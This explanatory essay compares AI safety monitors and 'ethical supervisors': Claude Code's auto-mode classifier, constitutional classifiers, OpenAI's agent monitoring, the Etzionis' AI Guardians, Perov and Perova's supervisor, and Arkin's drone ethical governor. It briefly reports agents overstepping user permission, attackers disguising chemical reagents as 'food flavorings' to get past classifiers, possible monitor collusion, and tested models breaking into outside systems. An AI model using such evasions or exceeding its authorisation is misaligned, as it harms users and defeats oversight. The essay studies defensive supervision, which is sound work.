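# Ethical supervisors for AI systems, and whether they must meet higher standards than the systems they supervise

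## What an ethical supervisor does and what a higher standard can mean

An ethical supervisor is a program that judges the outputs or actions of another AI system, the supervised system, against a set of norms and can block, change or report them. The supervised system may be a chatbot, an armed robot, or an agent (a language model that runs commands and uses software on a person's behalf). Engineers who build such programs mostly call them classifiers, monitors, guards or governors. The term "ethical supervisor" appears in philosophy, where Vadim Perov and Nina Perova wrote in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) that a supervisor "must have higher ethical abilities than the controlled AI". Engineers occasionally use the name too. *Copewell* (2026) describes a mental-wellness service whose several AI agents include an "Ethics Supervisor", which checks what the other agents write, flags replies that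 amount to a medical claim, and redirects conversations that drift from emotional support towards diagnosis.

One reason to use a program as the supervisor, rather than a person, is the volume of work. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher's view that agents now generate too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. Another reason is that people may not review requests carefully. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how carefully people review them, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's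 automated supervisor blocked 89% of them. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is still wide. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests, which is consistent with fatigue.

### The parts of a supervisor

Describing a supervisor requires saying what material it receives, which norms it applies, how it reaches a verdict and what it can do next. The supervisor in that experiment, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is a good example because Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes all four.

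A supervisor might receive the user's request, the supervised system's answer, its plan or its next action. Auto mode's classifier, itself a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations, because an agent could use them to persuade the classifier to approve something, and the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. When the company put the stripped text back, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped. When the classifier received only the commands, it missed the fewest violations but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

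The norms are a list of more than twenty block rules, with narrow exceptions. Among other things, they forbid the agent to destroy data irreversibly, send it externally, disable logging or skip a safety review. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. These norms concern damage and permission and are not a moral theory, but a program can be a supervisor without one.

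Auto mode checks each command in two stages. A fast first pass answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the command, a second pass reasons through the same material at length. Other builders have used logical proof or simulated the action's consequences.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software brings in a person, or ends the session if no one is present.

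### One request to a chatbot

A chatbot's supervisor does similar work on text. A student might upload a paper on snake venom to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and ask how to redesign one of the toxins. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains what could happen next.

Automated classifiers check the student's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so the paper alone could trigger a block even if the question were harmless. Anthropic writes the norms for such classifiers in a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language, and generates training examples from it. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the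 treaty on chemical weapons.

The same post describes how the judging can work. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes to produce each word), screens all traffic. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together. This fixes a weakness that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the conference paper on this design, found in the previous generation, which examined outputs in isolation. Attackers had persuaded models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the answers looked innocent when read without the questions.

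If a classifier fires, the answer stops before the first word or partway through. On some topics, including toxicology and molecular design, the software then reruns the request on Opus 5, a less capable model than Opus 5.5. The student sees a notice of the switch and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. A student who thinks the block was wrong can send feedback, and a life-sciences organisation can apply for verified access. Anthropic blocks any attempt to extract a model's internal reasoning and provides no substitute answer.

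### Before, during and after the act

Auto mode and the chatbot classifiers both intervene before harm is done, but many supervisors act later. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides supervision into control and oversight. Control happens before or during the system's operation, in engineering and day-to-day management, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or in policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to prevent future ones.

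Timing alone does not always show whether a check is oversight or control. A red team, a group that attacks a system before release to find its weaknesses, works in advance, yet Manheim and Homewood count its work as oversight because finding a fault does not stop it, and a control still has to do that. Output filters are also hard to classify, since the model has already written the text when the filter reads it. Manheim and Homewood compare a filter to a quality inspector at the end of a factory line. A manager can treat the inspector as a separate check on the line or as part of one larger system. They prefer the second view for filters, which makes the filter a control. That seems the right choice when asking whether harm gets through, because the user has not yet read the text when the filter checks it.

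A limit programmed into an agent's working environment, such as a sandbox that it cannot leave, is supervision before the act. Auto mode's check on each command is supervision during the act. OpenAI's monitor over its internal coding agents is a large example of supervision after the act. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI, and none at the highest level. A faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. In September 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all customer work in which its model GPT-6 Astra uses tools. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the monitoring an additional layer and the model's training the primary protection.

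Control and oversight have different weaknesses. Control works only if someone defines in advance what the system may do, or if a person can judge its actions on the spot. Oversight works only if someone can detect a failure, and they can correct it only if it can be undone. Oversight can therefore correct a fraudulent payment, which a bank can reverse the next day, but not the exposure of a password that an agent has posted on a public site.

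### Five meanings of "higher standard"

Someone who says that a supervisor must meet a higher standard than the system it supervises could mean any of these:

- *Stricter rules*: the supervisor applies or obeys norms that forbid more. A judge may not accept a gift that a shopkeeper could take.
- *Greater ability*: the supervisor is better at telling right from wrong in a given case. A driving examiner must notice the dangerous turn that the learner thought was fine.
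- *Stronger assurance*: there is better evidence that the supervisor works as specified. A police officer who carries a gun must keep passing a shooting test.
- *Greater independence*: the supervisor is less exposed to the faults, interests and influence of the supervised system. An auditor may not own shares in the company whose books she checks.
- *Fuller accountability*: the supervisor's decisions are recorded, explained and open to challenge to a greater degree. A judge gives reasons in writing, and the losing side can appeal.

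Stricter rules for a supervisor can mean that it applies strict norms to others or that it must follow them itself. A supervisor may be bound by a rule it does not enforce on others, as when a judge must refuse gifts but does not punish shopkeepers for accepting them.

In ordinary life, something can meet some of these standards without meeting others. A fire alarm has very little ability. It reacts to smoke but cannot tell burnt toast from a burning kitchen, as a child can. People want assurance that it will work, which they get from a test button, regular inspections and a long-lasting battery. A cleverer alarm that nobody had tested would be worse. People also want the alarm to be somewhat independent of the house, because one that runs only on the house's wiring may lose power in a fire.

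AI supervisors show the same pattern. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifiers guarding Anthropic's model Fable 5 are smaller than Fable 5 itself, which outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A classifier does not need to be able to carry out a request about a pathogen in order to recognise it. By contrast, in the discussion under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf said that it made sense to use mainly its most powerful models as monitors. The reply also accepted that models might collude, and said that OpenAI runs several monitors over every session, including older models. The powerful monitor is used for its ability, and the older models add second opinions that may not share the newest model's faults, though models from the same company are only partly independent. Perov and Perova's phrase "higher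 ethical abilities" most naturally means greater ability, which a supervisor could have without being tested or answerable to anyone.

### Misses and false alarms

A supervisor can make two kinds of error: a miss, where it lets a violation through, and a false alarm, where it blocks an acceptable output or action. Because violations are usually rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct blocks even when the false alarm rate is low.

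Say a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 violate the norms. The supervisor catches 95% of the violations, so it makes 950 correct blocks and 50 misses. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,000 outputs, which comes to 9,990. Of its 10,940 blocks, only about 9% are right. In general, if *v* is the share of outputs that violate the norms, *c* the share of violations caught and *f* the rate of false alarms, then the share of blocks that are right is *vc* / (*vc* + (1 − *v*)*f*). With *v* and *c* fixed, everything depends on *f*:

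| False-alarm rate | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 0.38% | 950 | 3,796 | about 20% |
| 0.05% | 950 | 500 | about 66% |

The two lower false-alarm rates come from reported results. Anthropic reports that its first constitutional classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and that the second generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic. The invented share of violations is also plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* estimates that, before any other safeguard acts, 99.9534% of that model's outputs comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. At that rate, and with the same 95% of violations caught, even a supervisor with a 0.05% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 47% of its blocks.

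The table keeps misses constant, which an operator usually cannot do. Auto mode's fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic found that adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test set had only 52 real cases, so 17% is about nine commands, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends on who designs the test, so a rate quoted without its test set is of little use. The full pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, and a later version missed 7% of the attacks that the firm Apollo Research devised.

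The misses show why stricter rules and better judgement are different things. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The rule already required consent, but the classifier applied it wrongly. Anthropic could forbid such overwriting, which would end these misses but also block every user who had really asked for it. It has already made this kind of change for sending code or secrets outside. Auto mode's rules now place such actions in a class that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants one must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

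Anthropic took the strict route with Fable 5 as well. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including many that were very likely harmless, because a broad rule could be ready weeks or months before a precise classifier. In August 2026, after rewriting the constitution to exempt harmless uses and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology. That figure counts only blocks, which either a looser rule or a more accurate classifier would reduce, and Anthropic changed both at once. It did check that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve a cure or a weapon), but this does not establish how many it misses. Dual-use virology requests still go to the weaker model whoever sends them, so while that rule stands, better judgement in the classifier will not help even a vaccine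 researcher whose purpose is obvious.

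## The AI guardian and AI Ethical Supervisor proposals

Eight years before Perov and Perova wrote about an ethical supervisor, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) proposed a similar program called an AI Guardian. The Etzionis wanted engineers to divide AI into two layers. Operational programs would do tasks such as driving cars or granting loans, and oversight programs would check that they followed the law and their programmers' guidelines, and correct them when they didn't. The Etzionis argued that most human institutions already work this way, since workers have supervisors and businesses have accountants. They did not want tight control, because a program that learns needs room to act on what it has learned.

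### Why people alone cannot oversee AI

Their case against purely human oversight rests on three features of AI. First, many programs keep learning after release. A self-driving car might be programmed to obey the speed limit, learn from traffic that other cars exceed it, and start speeding too, so a test before the car goes on sale cannot establish how it will drive a year later. Second, programs are opaque, sometimes because a company keeps its code secret and sometimes because even the programmers cannot understand it. Third, programs act without human approval. An automatic emergency brake stops the car when it detects a danger, whether or not the driver agrees.

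The law-review article *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary lawsuit. A bank has used an AI program for three years to decide on loans. It told the supplier not to use race or any stand-in for race, such as zip code. Black applicants nonetheless show the court that the bank refused them while lending to white applicants whose credit scores were no better. The court must decide whether the bank secretly asked for race to count or the program learned on its own that race predicts other things. The Etzionis argue that an expert witness cannot tell, because no human can read the program and it keeps no record of its steps. They conclude that the court needs another AI program to examine the bank's.

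That doesn't quite follow, because if the loan program kept no record, a second program has nothing more to read than the expert has. It could run more tests than any expert would have time for, and Oren Etzioni later moved in this direction. In *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, he and Li propose that an outside party query a system with hypothetical cases to see how its output changes when, for example, a defendant's gender is changed. Thousands of paired loan applications could show that race affects the bank's decisions, but not that anyone intended it. For that, the court would still want the bank's emails and its instructions to the programmers.

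The Etzionis have a stronger argument that a guardian needs a small fraction of the time a human inspector would take and can keep checking the speed limit without tiring. They add that guardians have no motives or interests of their own, and so are less likely to misuse private data. However, the company that builds a guardian does have interests, and the Etzionis expect carmakers to install some of these programs themselves, so a guardian's independence depends largely on who commissioned it.

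### Five kinds of guardian

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* names five kinds and gives each an example:

- *Interrogator*: a company has bought several hundred drones, and drones from the same manufacturer keep crashing. The interrogator finds out whether the cause is sabotage, a design flaw or the drone's software.
- *Auditor*: hospitals use a program called APACHE to help choose treatments in intensive care, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may find it hard to go against the program. The auditor reviews these decisions for the hospital.
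- *Monitor*: a program rides along in a self-driving car and keeps it from learning to speed.
- *Enforcer*: hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers. The enforcer warns the contractor, and if the contractor ignores the warnings, it alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its security clearance.
- *Ethics bot*: a program infers its owner's moral preferences from what the owner has done and instructs the owner's machines accordingly. It might tell a financial program to invest only in socially responsible companies and to make a yearly donation to the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

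The monitor is the closest of these to Claude Code's auto mode, because it works while the supervised system is acting. The interrogator and the auditor work afterwards. The enforcer has more power than any of them, since it can act against a company as well as a program. The ethics bot supplies norms to a machine but need not judge what the machine then does, so it is not strictly a supervisor.

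The proposals mostly leave open how the guardians and supervisors would work. The Etzionis suggest that researchers could formalise laws and values, train programs on dilemmas labelled with the desired outcome, or build off switches into AI systems. In 2025 and 2026 analysts and vendors took up the term "guardian agents" for AI that monitors other AI, as in Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* and Roval's *Guardian agents*.

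### Law for everyone, preferences for the rest

The Etzionis divide a community's values into two kinds. Some matter so much that the community enforces them by law, such as the bans on murder and theft. Others are left to each person, such as whether to give to charity or donate an organ. The Etzionis assign the legal values to interrogators, auditors, monitors and enforcers, and the personal ones to ethics bots.

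An owner could type in her own preferences, but Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that many would, because studies of pensions and organ donation show that most people keep the default setting even when the choice is simple. A bot could instead infer her preferences from her behaviour. If she buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and never buys Styrofoam cups, the bot would tell her car to use the air conditioning only on hot days. The Etzionis give the Nest thermostat as an existing example. It observes a household for a week and then sets the temperature to suit it. They concede that anything much more ambitious is still a matter for research.

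The Etzionis argue that the law covers one part of morality and the owner's habits cover the other, so there is "little need to teach machines ethics". A driverless car, for example, does not have to deliberate about stop signs, because the legislature has already done so. In an interview in R Street Institute's *Experts*, Amitai Etzioni said that legislation settles 90 percent of important behaviour. The figure is plainly rhetorical, but it shows how little he thought was left for machines to decide.

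One objection is that owners may have harmful preferences. A bot that copies a reckless driver might make the car speed past a school. The Etzionis reply that bots govern only what the law leaves open, and that society has judged those choices, "rightly or wrongly", not to be significantly harmful. This reply works for the school, where a speed limit exists, but much less well for a new technology that legislators have not yet considered, because the lack of a law there does not mean that society has judged the behaviour harmless.

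Some choices involve both law and preference. The law requires a car to yield to pedestrians, but a considerate driver gives them more room than required, and the Etzionis would let the bot set that margin. For freak accidents that neither law nor preference covers, they would leave who is harmed to chance and compensate the victims through no-fault insurance.

*Keeping AI Legal* raises a different worry, that guardians might enforce the law too well. Most people break some law at some time, and free societies rely on sporadic enforcement and forbid the police to search at random for any wrongdoing. Programs that monitor people continuously remove this leeway. The Etzionis propose laws to limit AI surveillance and guardians to audit the surveillance programs. They do not explain how much lawbreaking a guardian should overlook, though a car's monitor would have to apply some threshold whenever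 traffic moved slightly over the speed limit.

### The circuit breaker

The Etzionis write that a guardian must be capable enough that the system it oversees cannot outwit or short-circuit it, but it need not be more intelligent than that system. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects but is reliable, and which a person can trip in an emergency. On this view, a guardian needs stronger assurance more than greater ability.

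The comparison is weak because electric current does not adapt to the breaker. A program that learns may find any route its guardian fails to check, even if nobody meant it to, and a better learner will find more of them. *Keeping AI Legal* concedes something similar when it predicts that guardians "will need to become smarter" as operational programs improve. The two claims are compatible if the minimum ability a guardian needs rises with the supervised system's ability but can stay below it. The guardian would then need retesting whenever the supervised system improved.

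Oren Etzioni returned to the idea of a circuit breaker in an August 2026 GeekWire column, after several AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' systems. He doubts that training models to have good values will be enough, because a model that behaves well 99.9% of the time across millions of tasks a day still commits thousands of violations. He would instead put external limits on what a model can access, since a breaker "doesn't need to know what caused the surge". For example, Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, and cutting the connection would have worked whatever Claude believed.

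This differs from the 2016 guardian, a monitor in the car that had to judge whether the car was breaking the law. Etzioni's own arithmetic counts against any guardian that has to make judgments. Leaving out a connection requires no monitor that someone could persuade, but it helps only when the harm requires some access that the system can do without. In October, Etzioni (2026) recounted a debate with Tegmark, an MIT professor, in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*. The two agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that corporate self-regulation will not work. The second point suggests that someone other than the company should check the limits.

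The Etzionis admit they have "no new answer" to the question of who guards the guardians. They give people the final say over both layers and want an off switch on each. Caleb Watney, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, would also open the guardians' inputs and functions to public inspection.

### From ethical adviser to ethical supervisor

Vadim Perov, who heads the ethics department at Saint Petersburg State University's Institute of Philosophy, approached the subject by asking how people learn to act well. *Prospects for the Development of Artificial Moral Agent as Ethical Advisor* (Perov, 2023) starts from Aristotle's view that a good choice requires knowledge of virtue, of the person choosing and of the circumstances. Nobody could master all of that, but a program might hold much more of it than a person can and advise people while leaving the choice to them.

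An early attempt was Ask Delphi, a prototype from the Allen Institute for AI, which Oren Etzioni headed in 2016. It answered questions about everyday moral situations, and its makers acknowledged that its answers mostly reflected American culture. Perov considers four ways to develop the idea further. The first is to build an adviser on the values of another society, such as Russia, though he expects the same bias to reappear in a country of many peoples. The second is to fit an adviser to each user by analysing their past moral choices, much as advertisers do. This closely resembles the Etzionis' ethics bot, but Perov fears it would create a "bubble of moral filters", in which people hear only their own opinions. The third is to build advisers for single professions, which has the advantage that a profession's existing code contains a finite list of norms.

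Perov's fourth option is a program of "ethical oversight" or ethical audit for AI algorithms themselves. He calls it possibly the most promising, given the state of the technology, and suggests drawing its norms from documents such as Russia's 2021 code of AI ethics and the IEEE's P7000 standards. He expects it to make algorithms more transparent and better trusted. The note does not mention negative ethics or higher ethical abilities, which Perov and Perova add in their 2024 paper. The program also has a different role in that paper. It imposes restrictions on another program, unlike an adviser, whose opinion a person may ignore. Perov and Perova still call it "a kind of 'ethical assistant'", citing an article by the Etzionis that is mainly about ethics bots. They do not discuss the circuit breaker, so their demand for higher abilities is not a reply to it.

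### Why a hallucination is not a lie

Perov and Perova wrote their 2024 paper in response to AI hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false or senseless statements that look like information. They attribute it to the limits of the training data. Much like lies, false answers weaken trust and lead people to pursue imaginary goals, and the damage is greater because many users assume that a machine cannot be mistaken.

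Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Perov and Perova set out to answer, go further and speak of "artificial evil". They begin with the traditional division between natural evil, such as disease, and moral evil, such as murder. Technology moves the boundary: once people can prevent smallpox, a death from it becomes somebody's fault. Harm from an autonomous program seems to fit neither class. It is not natural, because people made the program, but it is not fully a human act either, because the program has escaped its makers' control. Floridi and Sanders therefore propose artificial evil as a third class.

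Perov and Perova reply that this leaves out norms. They hold that moral evil is the violation of a moral rule, and that only something that could have followed the rule can violate it. Flying into space does not break the law of gravity, and a program, which also runs according to the laws of nature, neither keeps nor breaks the rule against lying. They therefore class the harm a program does as physical evil that results from human activity, and hold its developers and users responsible. In a seminar abstract, *Проблема «искусственного зла»* ("The problem of 'artificial evil'"), Perov (2025) likewise argues that artificial moral agents can be evil only metaphorically, because they cannot depart from their algorithms.

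The appeal to natural law is not enough to support this argument, since human brains obey the laws of nature too. Something else must distinguish a liar from a chatbot, and Perov and Perova do list freedom, autonomy and responsibility among the conditions for breaking a norm. Someone who thinks a future program could meet those conditions will reject their conclusion. This disagreement matters little for a supervisor, because an invented fact can mislead its reader whether or not anyone lied.

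Better training data, limits on responses, continual testing and human supervision all reduce hallucinations, but Perov and Perova judged in 2024 that the level remained high. They suggest adding a stage that verifies information before the model answers. They also describe an AI Ethical Supervisor as one of the most promising directions. It would monitor how the AI functions and leave people to resolve their own moral problems.

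### Four reasons for prohibitions

Perov and Perova would base the supervisor on negative ethics, an ethics of prohibitions that puts avoiding evil before doing good, as in the medical maxim "do no harm." They give four reasons.

A supervisor exists to prevent dangers, so an ethics concerned with avoiding bad outcomes suits its purpose. Prohibitions also set only the outer limits of what an AI may do, which leaves room for existing systems to develop and for new ones to appear. Developers can begin with the least controversial bans and add others as they learn more about the risks. Negative ethics can also combine the strengths of deontology, which judges acts by rules, and consequentialism, which judges them by results. Perov and Perova think this would work especially well under what they call "norm-utilitarianism", apparently another name for rule utilitarianism, which holds that people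 should follow the rules that have the best consequences. They would add prohibitions from other theories, such as a ban on injustice.

Starting with a few agreed bans is sensible advice for anyone building a supervisor, who then does not have to settle moral philosophy first. The second reason holds only for narrow bans. Anthropic's original block on biology questions to Fable 5 was a prohibition, but it left biologists very little room. The fourth reason is overstated. The two theories disagree when breaking a rule would prevent a greater harm, and writing the rule as a prohibition does not remove that disagreement. If a hospital's chatbot could calm a dangerously agitated patient with a false reassurance, someone would still have to decide whether the ban on falsehood allows an exception.

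### The condition of higher ethical abilities

Perov and Perova make the central claim of this debate in one sentence, writing that the supervisor program "must have higher ethical abilities than the controlled AI". They then note the difficulty of "freeing this Supervisor from all the previously mentioned problems", which include hallucination and limited data. If the supervisor is itself a language model, it may invent facts while checking for invented ones, and adding another supervisor above it would raise the same difficulty.

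The paper does not resolve this, and it leaves most of the design open. It does not specify whether the supervisor is a language model, a set of fixed rules or a tool for human auditors, or whether the proposed verification stage is part of it. It describes no test that a supervisor must pass and no rate of misses or false alarms that would disqualify one. Perov and Perova do recognise that codes of AI ethics use terms differently, which makes the supervisor's principles hard to define.

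It is also unclear what an ethical ability is. The paper argues that a program can neither keep nor break a moral norm. If so, the supervisor, which is also a program, cannot be more virtuous or conscientious than the system it supervises. To be consistent with this argument, "higher ethical abilities" can mean at most greater skill at identifying outputs that people have prohibited. Engineers can measure this skill, but it is much more modest than the phrase suggests, and it may differ from one prohibition to the next.

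### An invented legal citation

Neither proposal includes a worked example like the following, but both designs have to handle it. A lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent that lets a tenant withhold rent when the heating fails. The chatbot gives a case name, court, year and page number, but the case does not exist.

In the Etzionis' scheme, a monitor would check the answer before the lawyer saw it. An auditor would ask the chatbot hundreds of legal questions with known answers and count the fabrications. If the lawyer had already filed the citation in court, an interrogator would try to find out whether the developers had knowingly caused the error, and an enforcer could warn the company and later its customers. The ethics bot would have no role, because a lawyer is not free to choose whether to cite fictitious cases to a judge. However, the rule against citing them binds the lawyer, and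 a guardian that enforces only the law needs a law that applies to the chatbot or its maker.

Perov and Perova's supervisor needs only a prohibition, not a statute. The prohibition has to concern the chatbot's output, for example "do not present a case as real unless it exists". "Do not lie" would not work because, on their account, the chatbot cannot lie. The supervisor would enforce the ban by blocking the answer or removing the invented citation. But a supervisor that removed every citation, real or invented, would also obey the ban, and it would be useless to the lawyer. Under negative ethics, this is objectionable only if withholding good information also counts as a harm. Rule utilitarianism could provide a reason to object, but the supervisor would then have to weigh benefits as well as enforce bans.

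How capable the checker must be depends on the error. A simple program that understands no law can catch an invented case by looking it up in a database, and this is the kind of error a circuit breaker handles best. The program also raises a false alarm whenever a genuine judgment is too recent to be in its database. If the case is real but the judge ruled for the landlord, the lookup succeeds and the false answer goes through. To catch that error, a supervisor must read the judgment and understand it better than the chatbot did, which is the greater ability that Perov and Perova ask for.

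Oren Etzioni's later idea of limiting access does not fit this case well, because the chatbot can write a false sentence without access to anything. But a developer could apply the idea to the output by letting the chatbot insert only citations it selects from the database. This would rule out invented cases without anyone judging the text, but the chatbot could still misread real ones.

### Where the proposals conflict

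The two proposals conflict less over ability than they seem to. The Etzionis deny that a guardian must be more intelligent than the system it supervises, while Perov and Perova require higher ethical abilities. A program could be much less intelligent than a chatbot but better at spotting invented cases, which would be consistent with both positions. They disagree about whether such a program needs any ethical ability of its own. The Etzionis leave moral decisions to legislators and owners, so a guardian only has to apply those decisions. Perov and Perova require ethical ability, even though the term can mean little under their view of machines.

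The ethics bot follows its owner's preferences, while negative ethics applies the same bans to everyone, but the two would often not conflict. A ban on deception has no bearing on whether a car should save fuel or a financial program should donate to charity, and the least controversial prohibitions are mostly laws already. The conflict arises over conduct that is wrong but legal, which includes most everyday lies. If a user wants an assistant to invent a polite excuse for missing a dinner, an ethics bot that has studied the user's past emails may well approve, while a supervisor with a general ban on falsehood would refuse. Perov and Perova could avoid this by limiting the ban to serious matters, but someone would then have to decide which matters are serious.

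The two proposals mean different things when they say that people keep the last word. Perov and Perova mean that a person decides whether to carry out what an AI proposes, and they hold that greater independence should not be allowed even if it becomes possible. They also wrote in 2024 that any use of generative AI remained under human control, which no longer describes agents that run most of their commands without asking. The Etzionis' off switch lets people end the supervision, but not overrule the supervisor while it is operating. In *Keeping AI Legal*, a passenger may override a driverless car to help people trapped in a burning vehicle, but if she then drives dangerously, the program can pull over and stop. A footnote explains that she remains subject to the monitor for as long as she drives and can avoid it only by not using the car.

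Either version of the last word requires a person who can still recognise a bad decision. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents give their overseers few ways to check them and that extended use of AI weakens the skills needed to do so. The position paper draws on research into automation but does not measure how fast those skills decline. The lawyer, for example, could lose the ability to assess a citation if she stops reading judgments because the chatbot summarises them, even though she would still have the final decision over it.

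## The ethical governor for armed robots

Neither the AI Guardian nor the AI Ethical Supervisor got beyond an outline, but engineers had already built a supervisor for armed robots. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated this "ethical governor" in a project funded by the US Army. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

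The governor sits between the robot's controller, the program that decides what the robot will do, and its actuators, which move the robot and release its weapons. Whenever the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor lets it through, changes it or blocks it. The governor does not choose targets. Arkin's group took the name from the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits.

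### From sensor data to a decision

The prototype ran in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions, with a drone as the robot. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe how the prototype processes a proposed strike.

An evidence generator turns the sensor data, the mission map and the proposed action into short statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (an area where commanders allow attacks). It posts these on a shared list called the blackboard, which it rebuilds every time the controller proposes an action. The robot's perception software assigns a degree of certainty to each identification. Before the mission, commanders set the minimum certainty required for an attack. The robot may not attack a target below that threshold, but it may move to get a better look.

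The governor then retrieves its active rules, called constraints, from two databases. Long-term memory contains the laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions. Short-term memory contains the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when and where force may be used on a particular mission. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, and is written both in ordinary language and as a logical formula. For example, the description of one prohibition forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means identified with enough certainty. The formula is broader than the description, because it also forbids attacking an enemy who stands near such a building.

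The software checks the prohibitions first. If any applies, it blocks the strike. If none does, it checks the obligations and allows the strike only if at least one applies.

A strike that passes both checks goes to the damage estimator. A person has already rated the target's military necessity (how much its destruction matters to the mission) from 1 to 5. At level 1 the prototype accepts no collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), at level 2 a low amount, and at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount. At level 5 it accepts even high damage, so the estimate can't block the strike, although the prohibitions still apply.

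The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and searches the points from which the drone could release it and destroy the target. It discards any point where releasing the weapon would break a prohibition, then picks the remaining point with the least expected harm. If that harm is too great for the target's rating, or no point is left, it tries the next weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it blocks the strike.

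The final gate, called the lethality permitter, allows or suppresses the action. If it suppresses the action, the drone resumes its mission, and the planning software and the human commander receive the constraint that caused the suppression.

### Why the default is not to fire

Once people have authorised the mission and accepted responsibility for it, a strike passes only if

*D* and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*ₙ) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or … or *O*ₘ) and *P*

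where *D* means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, each *F* is an active prohibition, each *O* is an active obligation, and *P* means that the expected damage is proportionate to military necessity. Every part must be true, so a single failure blocks the strike. A robot without orders has no obligations, which makes the second bracket false, and it cannot fire at all.

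Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot may kill only when killing is obligatory, not just permissible, partly because this makes it easier to establish who ordered the killing. This is stricter than the rule for human soldiers, since the laws of war generally let them attack enemy fighters without orders to do so.

Leaving out an obligation prevents a strike, but leaving out a prohibition can allow one, because the first bracket then has one fewer condition that could stop it. A missing fact can also allow a strike, because a prohibition needs evidence to apply. If the map omits a cemetery, the blackboard will have no statement about a cultural landmark, so the formula that protects cemeteries will not apply.

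### A funeral and a convoy

In both of Arkin, Ulam and Duncan's scenarios, the drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs and patrols two kill zones. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. They rated the military necessity of the targets at 2.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller orders an attack. The blackboard records that the drone has identified the target and that the target is a gathering of soldiers, inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. The last fact triggers the prohibition protecting cultural property, and the governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or estimating the damage. The scenario is based on a September 2006 Associated Press story about the military's decision not to bomb a group of Taliban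 at a funeral, so the program reached the same decision people had already made.

In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies. The estimator searches for a point from which to release a GBU-12 bomb. One candidate would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and others would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target with this rating. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. The expected harm counts as low, so the governor approves the strike.

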